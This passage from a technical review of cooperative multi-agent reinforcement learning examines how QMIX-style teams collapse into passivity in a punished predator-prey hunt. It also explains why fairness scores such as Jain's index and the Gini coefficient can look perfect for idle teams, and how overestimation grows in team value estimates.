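This threshold is 1/7 for a punishment of p = 2 and 1/4 for p = 5. A partner that chooses uniformly at random among six actions attempts the capture with probability 1/6, which is enough at p = 2 but not at p = 5. If the partner's greedy action is to hold back and ε has fallen to 5 per cent, it attempts the capture on only 0.8 per cent of steps, which is below both thresholds.

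The standard version of the task has six actions, since an agent can move in four directions, stay still or attempt a capture. In the version that Böhmer and colleagues describe, an agent can attempt a capture only from a cell next to the prey and cannot move into an occupied cell, so an agent beside a prey has at most five actions. A random partner beside the prey in open space then attempts the capture with probability 1/5, which is still between the two thresholds. Tao and colleagues instead describe an agent capturing a prey from the same cell, which would leave all six actions available.

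This argument about averages is exact for VDN, by the formula of Wan and colleagues, but the ideal QMIX can fit the payoffs more closely and so has different thresholds. Tao and colleagues analyse the same game with p = 2, starting from two agents that hold back. As ε approaches zero, the best monotonic fit assigns −2 to every joint action that includes an attempt and 0 to the rest. Its only error is at the joint capture, which it undervalues by 12. The joint capture occurs only when both agents explore at once, so this error has a weight proportional to ε². A fit that ranked the capture first would be wrong about lone attempts, which need only one agent to explore and so have a weight proportional to ε. For small ε, the fit that keeps the agents passive therefore has the lower loss.

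Tao and colleagues also find that the joint capture is a stable point at every ε. Both outcomes are therefore stable when ε is small. To see how small it has to be, let δ = ε/6 be the probability that a passive agent attempts a capture. The two fits then have average squared errors of

- 2δ²(1 − δ)(10 + p)²/(2 − δ) if they rank the capture last,
- 2δ(1 − δ)²p²/(1 + δ) if they rank it first.

Inaction is stable as long as the first error is smaller. The table gives results for six available actions unless it states five.

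| | p = 2 | p = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Partner must attempt the capture more often than | 14.3% | 25% |
| Partner chooses evenly among six actions | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Partner chooses evenly among five actions | 20% | 20% |
| Partner holds back, with ε = 0.05 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| VDN: holding back is stable if | ε < 0.86 | always |
| Ideal QMIX: holding back is stable if | ε < 0.29 | ε < 0.91 |

Training can stop at a stable point, but it won't necessarily do so. At ε = 0.05, the averaging rule makes holding back stable for VDN at any punishment above about 0.09, but agents that learn to capture early, while exploration is still high, can keep capturing.

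The model also leaves out larger groups. When three agents are beside a prey and each picks uniformly at random from six actions, attempting a capture is worthwhile on average if the punishment is below about 6.7. Whether an attempt appears worthwhile therefore depends on how often agents happen to gather around a prey.

### Eight agents and eight prey

Böhmer and colleagues' task puts eight agents and eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid. Each agent sees the 5 × 5 area around it. When two agents beside a prey try to capture it in the same step, the team receives 10 and the environment removes the prey and both agents. A lone attempt brings the punishment. An episode ends after 200 steps or when no agents remain. Because each capture removes two agents, the team can make at most four captures and earn at most 40 before discounting.

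With no punishment, VDN did as well as the coordination-graph method the paper introduces. As the punishment rose, VDN's results varied more between runs, and at a punishment of −1.5 it failed completely. At −2, QMIX, VDN and independent Q-learners all had a return of 0.

Other groups have since repeated the test. The table combines their results with those of Böhmer and colleagues. A dash means the text of these studies gives no separate result.

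| Method | How it works | No punishment | −2 | −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | Each agent learns alone from the team reward | – | Return of 0 | – |
| VDN | Adds the individual values | Solves it | Return of 0 | – |
| QMIX | Mixes them monotonically | Solves it | Return near 0 | Return near 0 |
| QPLEX | Satisfies IGM without limiting the joint values | Solves it | Fails | Return near 0 |
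| MADDPG, MASAC | Train policies with a central critic | – | Fail | – |
| QTRAN | Learns a separate, unrestricted joint value | – | Solves it, but slowly | – |
| Weighted QMIX | Gives less weight to apparently poor joint actions | Solves it | Solves it | Fails |
| Deep coordination graph | Adds a learned payoff for each pair of agents | Solves it | Solves it | – |
| Multi-round factorisation | Revises the joint action over several rounds | Solves it | Solves it | Best result |

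The results at −5 come from Tao and colleagues, who proposed the multi-round method. They report that the existing methods avoided the capture action as the punishment grew. Wan and colleagues found the same pattern with three punishments. VDN, QMIX and QPLEX failed at all three, Weighted QMIX succeeded only at −2, and their own method succeeded at all three. In *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), again only the proposed method consistently learned the best strategy at three punishments.

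Researchers who propose a new method usually choose the settings for its competitors too, so one such comparison is weak evidence about which method is best. The evidence that QMIX fails at −2 is much stronger, because several groups have reproduced the failure.

It also meets the definition of a degenerate solution, because the team earns about 0 when it could earn 40. Agents that kept attempting captures and failing would have a negative return, so a return that stays at 0 suggests that the agents neither capture prey nor try to do so alone.

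The agents may still move around. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a typical case in which they all crowd into a corner of the grid. That study also penalised the team 0.1 per step, so a team that avoided prey for a whole episode would lose 20. The agents are inactive in the sense that they don't use one particular action, and a measure of movement alone could miss this.

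Monotonicity does not prevent QMIX from learning to capture prey with a punishment of −2. In *CURO* (2022), QMIX earned no positive reward at this punishment when it trained on the task directly, but it solved the task after a curriculum of easier tasks. It succeeded even when each capture needed three agents, where the other three value-based methods compared, including Weighted QMIX, learned nothing useful. *CURO* attributes QMIX's original failure to the monotonicity constraint, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the constraint was still in place when the curriculum worked. The stable-point account fits both results, since QMIX can keep a good joint action once it has found it but may never reach it from a passive start.

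Böhmer and colleagues saw a similar split within a single method. When they connected only some pairs of agents in the coordination graph, some runs came close to the best return and others stayed at 0. They suggest that in the failed runs, the early successes came from pairs of agents that the graph did not connect. The greedy policy then stopped exploring captures, so connected agents never experienced the reward.

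### Longer and constant exploration

If passivity is stable only at low ε, keeping ε high for longer should help. Tao and colleagues tested this with three exploration schedules for QMIX. The standard schedule lowers ε from 1 to 0.05 over 50,000 steps, the second extends the decline to a million steps, and the third holds ε at 1 throughout training.

| Exploration schedule | Punishment −2 | Punishment −5 |
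|---|---|---|
| ε falls over 50,000 steps | Fails | Fails |
| ε falls over 1,000,000 steps | Learns to capture | Fails |
| ε stays at 1 | Learns to capture | Fails |

In the two-agent model at −2, passivity becomes stable for the ideal QMIX when ε drops below 0.29. The standard schedule reaches that point after about 37,000 steps and the long one after about 740,000, so the long schedule gives the agents twenty times as long to discover joint captures first. Once they have learned to capture, lowering ε does not make them stop in this model, because joint capture is stable at every ε.

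The schedule also affects the replay buffer, which held 5,000 episodes in these experiments. If episodes last the full 200 steps, the standard decline covers about 250 of them, a twentieth of the buffer, while the long decline can cover enough to fill it.

The failures at −5 are harder to explain. They agree with the theory under the two annealed schedules, since ε falls below 0.91 within the first tenth of either decline. But with ε fixed at 1, the agents' greedy actions do not affect the actions in the data, so the feedback loop that should trap the agents is missing. In the two-agent game with uniform sampling, the best monotonic fit at p = 5 would rank the joint capture first, so the ideal QMIX would succeed where the trained one failed. The fit's total squared error over the 36 joint actions is about 179, and would be 205 if it ranked the capture last.

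Average payoffs match the results better. When both agents choose evenly among six actions at p = 5, a capture attempt earns −2.5 on average and any other action earns −0.83. If early updates behave like VDN, they would push the value of capturing below that of the other actions. At p = 2 the averages are 0 and −0.33, so the same updates would favour capturing. This would explain all the results with ε at 1, but it is an inference from a two-agent game. With eight agents, joint captures may also be too rare for the network to learn their value, and the training targets depend on the agents' later greedy actions.

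More exploration can even lower QMIX's chance of learning the best joint action. Mahajan and colleagues prove that a higher epsilon-greedy exploration rate has this effect within a fixed number of steps, for the family of games in their theorem on uniform sampling. In those games, the best joint action gives slightly more reward than a safe one, and many nearby joint actions give none. Random data therefore favour the safe action, whereas in the hunt at −2 they favour the capture. Wan and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their one-step games, where fewer stable joint actions remained as ε rose, but the last one was not always the best.

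Results in StarCraft are similarly mixed. When Rashid and colleagues lengthened the decline of ε from 50,000 steps to a million on two of the easier maps, Weighted QMIX clearly did better than QMIX. They attribute this to QMIX being trained to fit the values of many poor joint actions, which it fails to represent. On the very hard map *corridor*, however, QMIX with the longer schedule was the only method in the main comparison to win at all. On another very hard map, the extra exploration helped no method.

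These StarCraft failures are probably not the same kind of collapse. Böhmer and colleagues conclude from their tests that the StarCraft benchmark is unlikely to suffer from relative overgeneralisation. Tao and colleagues explain that one agent's action at a single step usually changes only the damage it deals, so a small mistake in coordination does little harm. In their illustrative table of relative payoffs for two units choosing among three enemies, attacking the same enemy is best, but attacking any enemy gives a higher payoff than holding fire, whatever the other unit does. Passivity therefore lacks the advantage it has in a hunt that punishes lone attempts.

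### Shared network parameters

QMIX agents usually share one set of network weights, which could also contribute to a collapse. If one agent attempts a capture alone and the team is punished, the update lowers the shared network's estimate of the value of capturing. Other agents may then avoid captures without having attempted any. But a successful capture raises the estimate for every agent in the same way. Sharing weights also makes two agents in similar positions more likely to choose the same action, which helps when both need to attack at once.

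Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that sharing a policy is a cause of failure in a different setting. They placed 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid, where each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. All the agents used the same deep Q-network, which took an agent's own last action and those of its neighbours as input.

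Each agent received 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 1 + D and the cooperator received −D. The agents explored by choosing actions with probabilities based on their learned values and a temperature. Higher temperatures made the choices more random, and the temperature fell during training. Averaged over 30 runs, cooperation declined as either D or exploration increased. The difference between the learned values of cooperating and defecting also shrank towards zero, while the values stayed bounded. Training had settled on little cooperation instead of diverging.

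To test whether sharing a network was responsible, Weng and Lee divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. For each level of exploration, they measured the largest D at which cooperation stayed above a set threshold. This limit fell steadily as exploration increased when there was one network, but with ten it fell at first and then partly recovered.

The comparison does not show that less sharing produces more cooperation. The grouped agents cooperated so much less overall that Weng and Lee set the level at 15 per cent for them, compared with 55 per cent for the single network. The trend recovered within the grouped agents, but from a much lower start.

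Weng and Lee found better evidence for part of their explanation by adding information to the network's input. The same local situation can call for different actions early and late in training, and the original input did not show the stage of training. When they added both the temperature and a measure of training progress, cooperation no longer declined as exploration increased. Adding only the temperature improved results at low exploration but made them worse than with the original input at high exploration.

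An additional test was meant to show that the decline persists when agents act greedily. But the temperature during evaluation was 1, which by the paper's formula makes choices more random than the 0.1 used in the main tests. The test therefore provides little evidence about greedy behaviour.

Several differences limit what these results imply for QMIX. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each agent has its own reward, and in a single round it gains D by defecting whatever its neighbour does. In the hunt all agents receive the same reward, so none can gain at the team's expense. Weng and Lee's network also has no mixing network or monotonicity constraint, and they acknowledge that methods with centralised critics may avoid the problem. More exploration reduced cooperation in their game but rescued QMIX at −2.

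Their point about missing information could still apply, because QMIX agents do not normally observe ε either. A partner's failure to attack may look the same whether it is random or comes from a settled policy.

*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also warns that full parameter sharing can limit performance, but its argument concerns methods that train policies directly. The closest evidence from the hunt favours sharing. When Böhmer and colleagues trained their coordination-graph method at −2, the version with parameter sharing quickly learned a near-optimal policy, while the version without any sharing learned too slowly to solve the task. Independent networks each receive less experience, which matters when joint captures are rare. Their method values pairs of actions directly, so the result cannot establish how sharing affects QMIX. A direct test would train QMIX on the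 same hunt with and without shared weights, under an exploration schedule known to work at −2.

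## Why a fairness score can be perfect when the team fails

The hunters that stopped attempting captures all achieved nothing. Their return shows the failure, but researchers who care about how agents share work or reward often also report a fairness score, and some add one to the training reward. The usual scores measure only how evenly the agents divide a total, so they can saturate (reach or nearly reach their best possible value) when every agent has equally little.

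### Two measures of equality

For amounts x_1, …, x_n, such as each agent's reward or its number of completed tasks, Jain's index is

J = (Σ x_i)² / (n · Σ x_i²).

If no amount is negative and at least one is positive, J ranges from 1/n, when one agent has everything, to 1, when all agents have the same amount. J also equals 1/(1 + CV²), where CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean.

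The Gini coefficient runs in the opposite direction. It adds up the differences between all pairs of agents and divides by the mean amount x̄:

G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2n² · x̄).

It is 0 when all amounts are equal and (n − 1)/n when one agent has everything, which is 2/3 for three agents.

Multiplying every amount by the same positive number changes neither measure, because the factor cancels.

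| Amounts | Total | Jain's index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 20, 10, 6 | 36 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| 30, 0, 0 | 30 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The second team does a hundredth of the first team's work but has the same fairness scores. The third team has worse scores, even though it does the most work and its worst-off agent does 60 times as much as anyone in the second team.

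*Hermes* (2021), a study of how devices can share radio spectrum, counts this scale invariance as an advantage of Jain's index. In *FairTest*, Wang and Xie (2026) use the index to search for unfair episodes in trained teams, including QMIX teams. They note that (3, 1, 2) and (6, 2, 4) have the same score and accept this because they study only how the total is divided. That is reasonable as long as nobody reads the index as a measure of performance.

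Because the index is scale-invariant, it stays the same when all workloads grow by the same factor. A fairness term used in training therefore gives the team no reason to do more work overall, so that incentive has to come from the task reward.

### When no agent has done anything

Both formulas give 0/0 for an idle team, and no value is a natural substitute, because the index of (t, t, t) is 1 and the index of (t, 0, 0) is 1/3 for every positive t, however small. *AdaFair-MARL* (Ekpo, Liur and colleagues, 2025) excludes the all-zero case from its proofs for this reason, but a program still has to return something in that case.

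An idle team's fairness score depends on how the code avoids dividing by zero. Adding a tiny constant to the denominator of Jain's index, a common fix, gives an idle team 0. Adding the constant to the numerator as well gives it 1. *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Aloor, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) uses a related score for agents that travel to goals, the mean distance travelled divided by the sum of the standard deviation and a small constant. A team that never moves scores 0, the worst value, but if all the agents move the same short distance, the standard deviation is zero and the score can be very large.

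The convention also matters for teams that are nearly idle. Suppose three agents each complete one task in an episode with probability 0.1, independently of one another. In 73 per cent of episodes nobody completes anything, and in most of the rest only one agent completes a task. The same behaviour produces four very different reports.

| Way of reporting | Jain's index |
|---|---|
| Mean over episodes, idle episodes scored 1 | 0.83 |
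| Mean over episodes, idle episodes scored 0 | 0.10 |
| Mean over episodes, idle episodes left out | 0.37 |
| Index of each agent's average workload | 1.00 |

The last row needs no special convention because all three averages are 0.1. Averaging workloads before computing the index can therefore produce a perfect fairness score for a team that hardly works.

### Negative and shared rewards

Jain's index squares its inputs, so it is 1 when three agents each lose 10, just as it is when they each gain 10. This matters in one of the tasks that Wang and Xie test, in which three predators chase a prey and each predator's reward at each step is minus its distance from the prey. Suppose two predators stay close and the third falls behind, with total rewards of −1, −1 and −10. The index is 0.47, and the study counts an episode as unfair if the index is below 0.80. If all three fall behind and each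 receives −10, the index is 1 and the study does not count the episode as unfair.

Negative rewards cause other problems. Rewards of 5, −5 and 0 give a Jain's index of 0, below the supposed minimum of 1/3. The Gini coefficient has the mean in its denominator, so it is negative when the mean is negative. For rewards of −1, −1 and −10 it is −0.5, and a training penalty proportional to it would reward unequal losses.

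A more basic problem is that QMIX agents share one reward, the setting that *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) calls cooperative. If we enter that shared reward once for each agent, the fairness index is always 1 unless the total is zero. In the version of the hunt that deducts 0.1 from the team's reward at each step, a full episode without a capture gives every agent −20 and the team a perfect fairness score, the same score it would get for capturing as many prey as possible.

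A useful fairness score for a QMIX team must be based on a quantity that differs between agents, such as completed tasks, data sent or energy used. Near-equal credit inside the mixing network doesn't show that the agents do equal work.

### How a fairness penalty can favour idling

Suppose a team earns a return of 3 with a Gini coefficient of 0.5, and the training reward subtracts 10 times that coefficient. The team nets 3 − 5 = −2. An idle team earns no return, and if the program sets its undefined Gini coefficient to 0, it nets 0. Training then favours idling over this policy, as it would at any penalty weight above 6. If the program sets the undefined value to 1 instead, the idle team nets −10 and training no longer favours idling.

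A team that divides its work equally and earns a positive return would still do better than an idle one. But an idle team usually has to pass through unequal stages to get there, since someone has to complete the first task. Two related methods show the problems this can cause.

Ekpo, La and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare*, introduce FairSkillMARL, which changes the reward at each step to

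R − λ · (αG + (1 − α)M).

Here R is the task reward, λ the penalty weight, G the Gini coefficient of the agents' completed subtasks and M a measure of how badly those subtasks match the agents' skills. M is also 0/0 when no subtask is complete. The later method, AdaFair-MARL, replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts itself. It sets a threshold τ for Jain's index and trains on

R − λ · (τ − J).

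The multiplier λ rises while the index is below the threshold and falls while it is above, staying between 0 and 20. Its loss is a standard Lagrangian, which turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one.

The next table applies both formulas to a team of three as it completes its first tasks. The calculations assume running totals, a weight of 1 with α = 1 for FairSkillMARL, and a multiplier of 20 with τ = 0.85 for AdaFair-MARL.

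| Tasks completed by each agent | Gini penalty per step | AdaFair-MARL term per step |
|---|---|---|
| None, with idleness coded as perfectly fair | 0 | +3 |
| None, with idleness coded as perfectly unfair | −1 | −17 |
| 1, 0, 0 | −0.67 | −10.3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | −0.33 | −3.7 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | +3 |

If the code treats idleness as fair, an AdaFair-MARL team receives a reward of 3 at every step for doing nothing. The first completed task earns one point of task reward but lowers the fairness term by 13.3 at each step until a second agent contributes. The first agent to act is then like a hunter that attacks alone. If the code treats idleness as unfair, the first completed task raises the fairness term by 6.7, and the constraint encourages the team to start working.

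The pseudocode for AdaFair-MARL applies the term once per episode, to the final workloads. The term therefore does not penalise workloads that are unequal only partway through an episode, but the value assigned to an idle team still determines whether idling brings a bonus or a penalty.

These incentives follow from the formulas. Neither study reports a team that stopped working because of a fairness term.

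### What studies of trained teams report

Searches of preprints on multi-agent fairness, including work on scheduling, spectrum sharing and drones, found no direct report of a QMIX team with a fairness index near 1 and a poor return. Such runs may well exist, since some studies don't publish the results that would reveal them. For example, Wang and Xie count unfair episodes but give no returns. In their pursuit task, random testing found 433 unfair episodes for QMIX and 883 for independent Q-learners within the same testing budget. QMIX may have had fewer because its predators chased the prey better together, or because they stayed at more equal distances from it.

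Other methods could produce the same pattern. Aloor and colleagues, who did not use QMIX, trained teams of three agents to reach three goals while avoiding obstacles. When the agents received no information about the goals, they wandered and could not reach them. The fairness score compares distances travelled, so a team that fails would look fair if its agents wandered equally far, even though they were not idle. This follows from the definition of the score, not from a measurement.

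A failing policy can also get a low fairness score. *SCOPE* (2026) compares ways of positioning drones that serve as mobile base stations and uses Jain's index to measure how evenly the drones share the load. An untrained neural network policy had the lowest index of all the methods because it failed to spread the traffic across the drones.

Studies that train QMIX for practical allocation tasks report no collapse either. Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness-Oriented User Scheduling for Bursty Downlink Transmission Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used it to decide which mobile users receive data. Their reward at each step is

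sigmoid(change in the users' total data rate) − exp(−J),

where J is Jain's index of the changes in individual rates. These rates are averages since each user arrived, so they fall whenever a user receives nothing. If all users' rates fall by the same amount, J is 1 and the fairness term is at its best. What prevents this from being attractive is the first term, which gets worse as the total rate falls. The fairness term is also bounded and can change the reward by at most 0.63 per step.

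The trained scheduler did well for the users with the lowest data rates, with a median fifth-percentile rate of 113.40 bits per transmission interval, against 79.56 for the best conventional scheduler on this measure. The average rate was lower, at 456.94 against 514.97. The agents traded some total output for a more even distribution, as a fairness term is supposed to make them do.

*Cooperative EV Charging Assignment Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach, 2026) compares QMIX with independent Q-learners on a task in which six charging stations decide which electric vehicles to accept. QMIX accepted 94.0 per cent of requests and the independent learners 72.4 per cent, but the coefficient of variation of the stations' loads was 0.551 for QMIX and 0.531 for the independent learners. These values correspond to a Jain's index of about 0.77 and 0.78, so the index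 alone would slightly favour the team that turned away many more drivers. A bonus for balancing loads did not help QMIX, whose reward per decision was 0.759 with the bonus and 0.809 without it, although this comparison used only one random seed.

### Unequal but successful teams in a simulated hospital

The experiment in *AdaFair-MARL* is the clearest contrary case. Three agents have to resuscitate a patient within 50 steps. They must fetch a board, place it under the patient, perform chest compressions, fetch a ventilation mask and give rescue breaths, in that order. The shared reward is the number of newly completed steps in this chain. An agent's workload is the number of tasks it completes, excluding moving and waiting.

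Ekpo and colleagues trained plain QMIX, QMIX with two fixed fairness penalties, and AdaFair-MARL with four thresholds, all for 1.25 million steps with five random seeds. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Method | Task success | Penalty weight or multiplier | Jain's index | Episodes that met the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 0.83 ± 0.02 | 0 | 0.33 ± 0.10 | – |
| QMIX with fixed penalty | 0.87 ± 0.02 | 10 | 0.43 ± 0.14 | – |
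| QMIX with fixed penalty | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 30 | 0.47 ± 0.12 | – |
| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.55 | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 3.6 ± 3.1 | 0.60 ± 0.28 | 100% |
| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.65 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 5.6 ± 2.1 | 0.64 ± 0.02 | 100% |
| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.75 | 0.90 ± 0.06 | 7.4 ± 7.6 | 0.67 ± 0.24 | 99% |
| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.85 | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 0.93 ± 0.15 | 99% |

Plain QMIX usually completed the task but divided the work very unequally. The shared reward does not discourage one agent from doing everything. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) found that when agents are less skilled, or the task is harder for them, unfair strategies such as fixed roles are the only effective way to keep performance high. Fixed roles are also easier to learn when the agents' input includes an identity code. *Learning Random Access Schemes for Massive Machine-Type Communication with MARL* (Jadoon, Pastore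 and colleagues, 2023) studied radio access with VDN and QMIX, and found that devices shared the channel fairly without such codes but learned an unfair policy with them.

None of the fairness terms made the hospital team idle, which was the danger described above. Success was higher with each term than without one, even with a fixed penalty of 30. The fairness figures are harder to accept.

With three agents, Jain's index cannot fall below 1/3 once anyone has completed a task. If this minimum held in every episode, a mean of 0.33 would require one agent to do all the counted work in almost all of them, and the standard deviation could not be 0.10. The figures are consistent only if some episodes scored below 1/3. This would happen if the code gives 0 to an episode with no completed work, which fits the paper's stated range of 0 to 1 for the index. This convention would also explain why the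 constraint did not reward idling.

Some results reported for AdaFair-MARL contradict each other. If 99 per cent of episodes had a Jain's index of at least 0.75, the mean would be at least 0.74, but the reported mean is 0.67. At a threshold of 0.65, every episode reportedly met the constraint, yet the mean is 0.64. At a threshold of 0.55, the mean of 0.60 is possible, but values between 0.55 and 1 with that mean can have a standard deviation of at most 0.14, half the reported 0.28. The columns for thresholds and Jain's index may describe different episodes or different calculations.

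At the strictest threshold, the multiplier ended at its cap of 20 in every run, which normally means that the team keeps violating the constraint, even though the final workloads had a mean index of 0.93. This could be because the multiplier responds to the index throughout the episode. Early on, when only one agent has completed anything, the index is 1/3 however fairly the episode ends.

The increase in fairness at this threshold is probably real, because it is large and the difference from the fixed penalties was statistically significant. The difference was not significant at thresholds of 0.55 and 0.75 after correction for multiple comparisons. The claim that AdaFair-MARL reliably enforces any threshold the user chooses depends on the column that does not fit the others.

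### What the earlier hospital study compared

Ekpo and colleagues, who introduced the hospital simulation and FairSkillMARL in an earlier study, also found that value-based methods, including QMIX, produced unequal workloads when trained without a fairness term. They then varied α with λ fixed at 1, using four random seeds.

| α | Task success | Gini coefficient | Average shares of the work (%) |
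|---|---|---|---|
| 0, labelled "Workload" | 0.06 ± 0.04 | 0.42 | 46, 37, 17 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 0.39 | 45, 37, 18 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 ± 0.06 | 0.33 | 45, 35, 20 |
| 1 | 0.05 ± 0.02 | 0.32 | 47, 39, 14 |

In the formula, α = 1 penalises only unequal workloads and α = 0 penalises only poor skill matching, but the results table labels α = 0 "Workload". The Gini coefficients fit the formula, since they fall as α gives them more weight. If the program followed the formula, the study's main result, a success rate of 0.13 against 0.06, compares the combined penalty with pure skill matching, not with pure workload balancing as stated in the conclusion.

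The row with the lowest Gini coefficient also has the lowest success rate, but the differences are too small to make this an example of fairness without performance. When λ is 0 the penalty vanishes, so α should make no difference, yet two such rows elsewhere in the study have Gini coefficients of 0.27 and 0.32. In the study's comparison of specialised teams at λ = 1, the order of the success rates is reversed, with 0.10 for α = 0 and 0.07 for α = 0.7.

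A different method, the Fair-Efficient Network (FEN), had the best result on both measures. *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang and Lu, 2019) describes FEN, in which a controller switches between several sub-policies to maximise a reward that combines fairness and efficiency. At λ = 4, FEN had a success rate of 0.43 and a Gini coefficient of 0.25. The standard deviation of its success rate was 0.44, so at least one of the four runs probably did very well and at least one very badly.

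These figures also show that averaging the agents' shares before calculating the Gini coefficient can hide inequality. In one of the rows with λ = 0, the agents' average shares were 33, 37 and 30 per cent, which would give a Gini coefficient of 0.04, but the reported value is 0.27. Different agents probably did most of the work in different episodes or runs, and averaging cancelled out these differences.

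### Telling a fair team from an idle one

The return is the most direct check, but it must be compared with both a team that acts at random and a team that never takes the productive action. In the hunt with a punishment of −2, two agents beside a prey lose 0.28 per step on average if they choose uniformly at random among six actions, and nothing if they hold back. A passive team therefore beats the random baseline, and only the comparison with the second baseline shows that it has learned nothing useful.

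Total completed work gives a second check, which helps most when the reward is hard to interpret. Wireless studies often report it. *Fair Dynamic Spectrum Access via Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists total throughput beside Jain's index, and *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Channel Access in WLANs* (2024) adds delay and collision rate. The total should include only productive work and not, for example, distance travelled, since hunters that crowd into a corner of the grid may all have travelled a similar distance.

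Some fairness measures get worse when agents do nothing, such as the average age of waiting packets, which Jadoon and colleagues use. A packet's age grows by one in each time slot until the device sends it successfully, so silence raises the age for every device. In their example with three users, two schemes have the same average delay, but the average age is 1.23 when one user waits much longer than the others and 1.00 when the waiting is more even. If all three had stayed silent for the full ten slots with a packet waiting from the start, the average age would have been about 4.5.

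The worst-off agent's outcome shows when everyone in a team has very little. However, it is 0 whether the whole team is idle or only one agent is. Reporting the team's total alongside it distinguishes the two cases.

Alpha-fairness combines the size and the division of the outcomes in one number. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add up a utility for each agent's return x:

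U_α(x) = x^(1−α)/(1 − α), or ln x when α = 1.

At α = 0 the sum is the total return. As α grows, agents with low returns matter more, and in the limit only the worst-off agent counts. This α is unrelated to the one in FairSkillMARL.

| Returns | Total | Worst-off agent | Jain's index | Alpha-fairness, α = 1 | Alpha-fairness, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 6.91 | −0.30 |
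| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | −6.91 | −30 |
| 20, 10, 6 | 36 | 6 | 0.81 | 7.09 | −0.32 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | −∞ | −∞ |

Alpha-fairness gives very different scores to the two teams with a perfect Jain's index. Whether the equal team ranks above the more productive unequal one depends on α, so the choice between equality and output is explicit. It also works when all agents share one reward, because the sum then rises and falls with the team's return.

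The formula needs positive returns, so Xu and colleagues add a constant ν to each return. Without it, returns of (20, 20, 0) score −∞ at α = 1, the same as an idle team. With ν = 1, they score 6.09 and the idle team scores 0. If every agent can lose 20, however, ν has to exceed 20, which makes differences between small returns count for less.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of objective can also guide training. *Deep Multi-User Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Dynamic Spectrum Access* (2017) trained users to maximise the sum of the logarithms of their data rates, which is alpha-fairness with α = 1. The users often learned to share the channels almost equally while avoiding collisions and idle time slots. The study did not use QMIX, but its objective avoids the incentive problem of a Gini penalty, because a user that sends nothing lowers the score even if the other users also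 send nothing.

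## Regularisers against inflated team values

A fairness penalty changes the reward the team learns from, whereas other regularisers act on the learned values. Several target overestimation, in which the team value rises far above the return the team earns. In the worst runs, the estimates grow without limit and performance collapses.

### From noisy estimates to an inflated target

The target in Q-learning includes the highest estimated value at the next step. If several actions are equally good and each estimate has a random error that averages zero, the highest estimate tends to have a positive error, so the target is too high on average. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) credits Sebastian Thrun and colleagues with identifying this bias.

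A team maximises over many more joint actions than a single agent has actions. *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Pan, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with n agents and K actions each, where every joint action has a random estimate between 0 and 1. Each estimate averages 0.5, but the largest averages K^n/(K^n + 1). With five actions, that is 0.83 for one agent and 0.99 for three. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, *QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the bias from maximising is at most σ√(2n ln K), a bound that grows with the square root of the number of agents.

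Both calculations treat the errors of different joint actions as independent. In QMIX the joint actions share errors, because nK individual values determine all K^n team values. For a plain sum of individual values with independent errors, the bias still grows as √n relative to the standard deviation of the team value's error. Each agent's maximum adds the same bias, so the total bias is proportional to n, while the standard deviation is proportional to √n.

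The mixing network's slope scales the errors in individual values. In a small example, three agents have five actions each, every action is truly worth 0, and each individual value has an error spread evenly between −1 and 1. The largest of m such errors averages (m − 1)/(m + 1), or 2/3 for five actions. If the mixing network has the same slope g = ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i for every agent, the next team value is too high by an average of 3 · g · 2/3 = 2g. With γ = 0.99, the target is too high by an average of 1.98g.

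Training then fits the network to this target. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer*, work out the effect of one gradient step on estimates that were correct beforehand. If the target is too high by Δy and the learning rate is α, the step raises each individual value by 2αΔy · g. Passing these increases through the mixing network multiplies them by g again, so the team value rises by about

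2αΔy · Σ_i (∂Q_tot/∂Q_i)².

For the three agents and α = 0.01, the two steps give these errors:

| Mixing slope g | Error in the target | Rise in each individual value | Rise in the team value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 3.96 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 5.94 | 0.36 | 3.21 |

Doubling the slope makes the final error eight times as large, since the slope enters once through the target and twice through the update.

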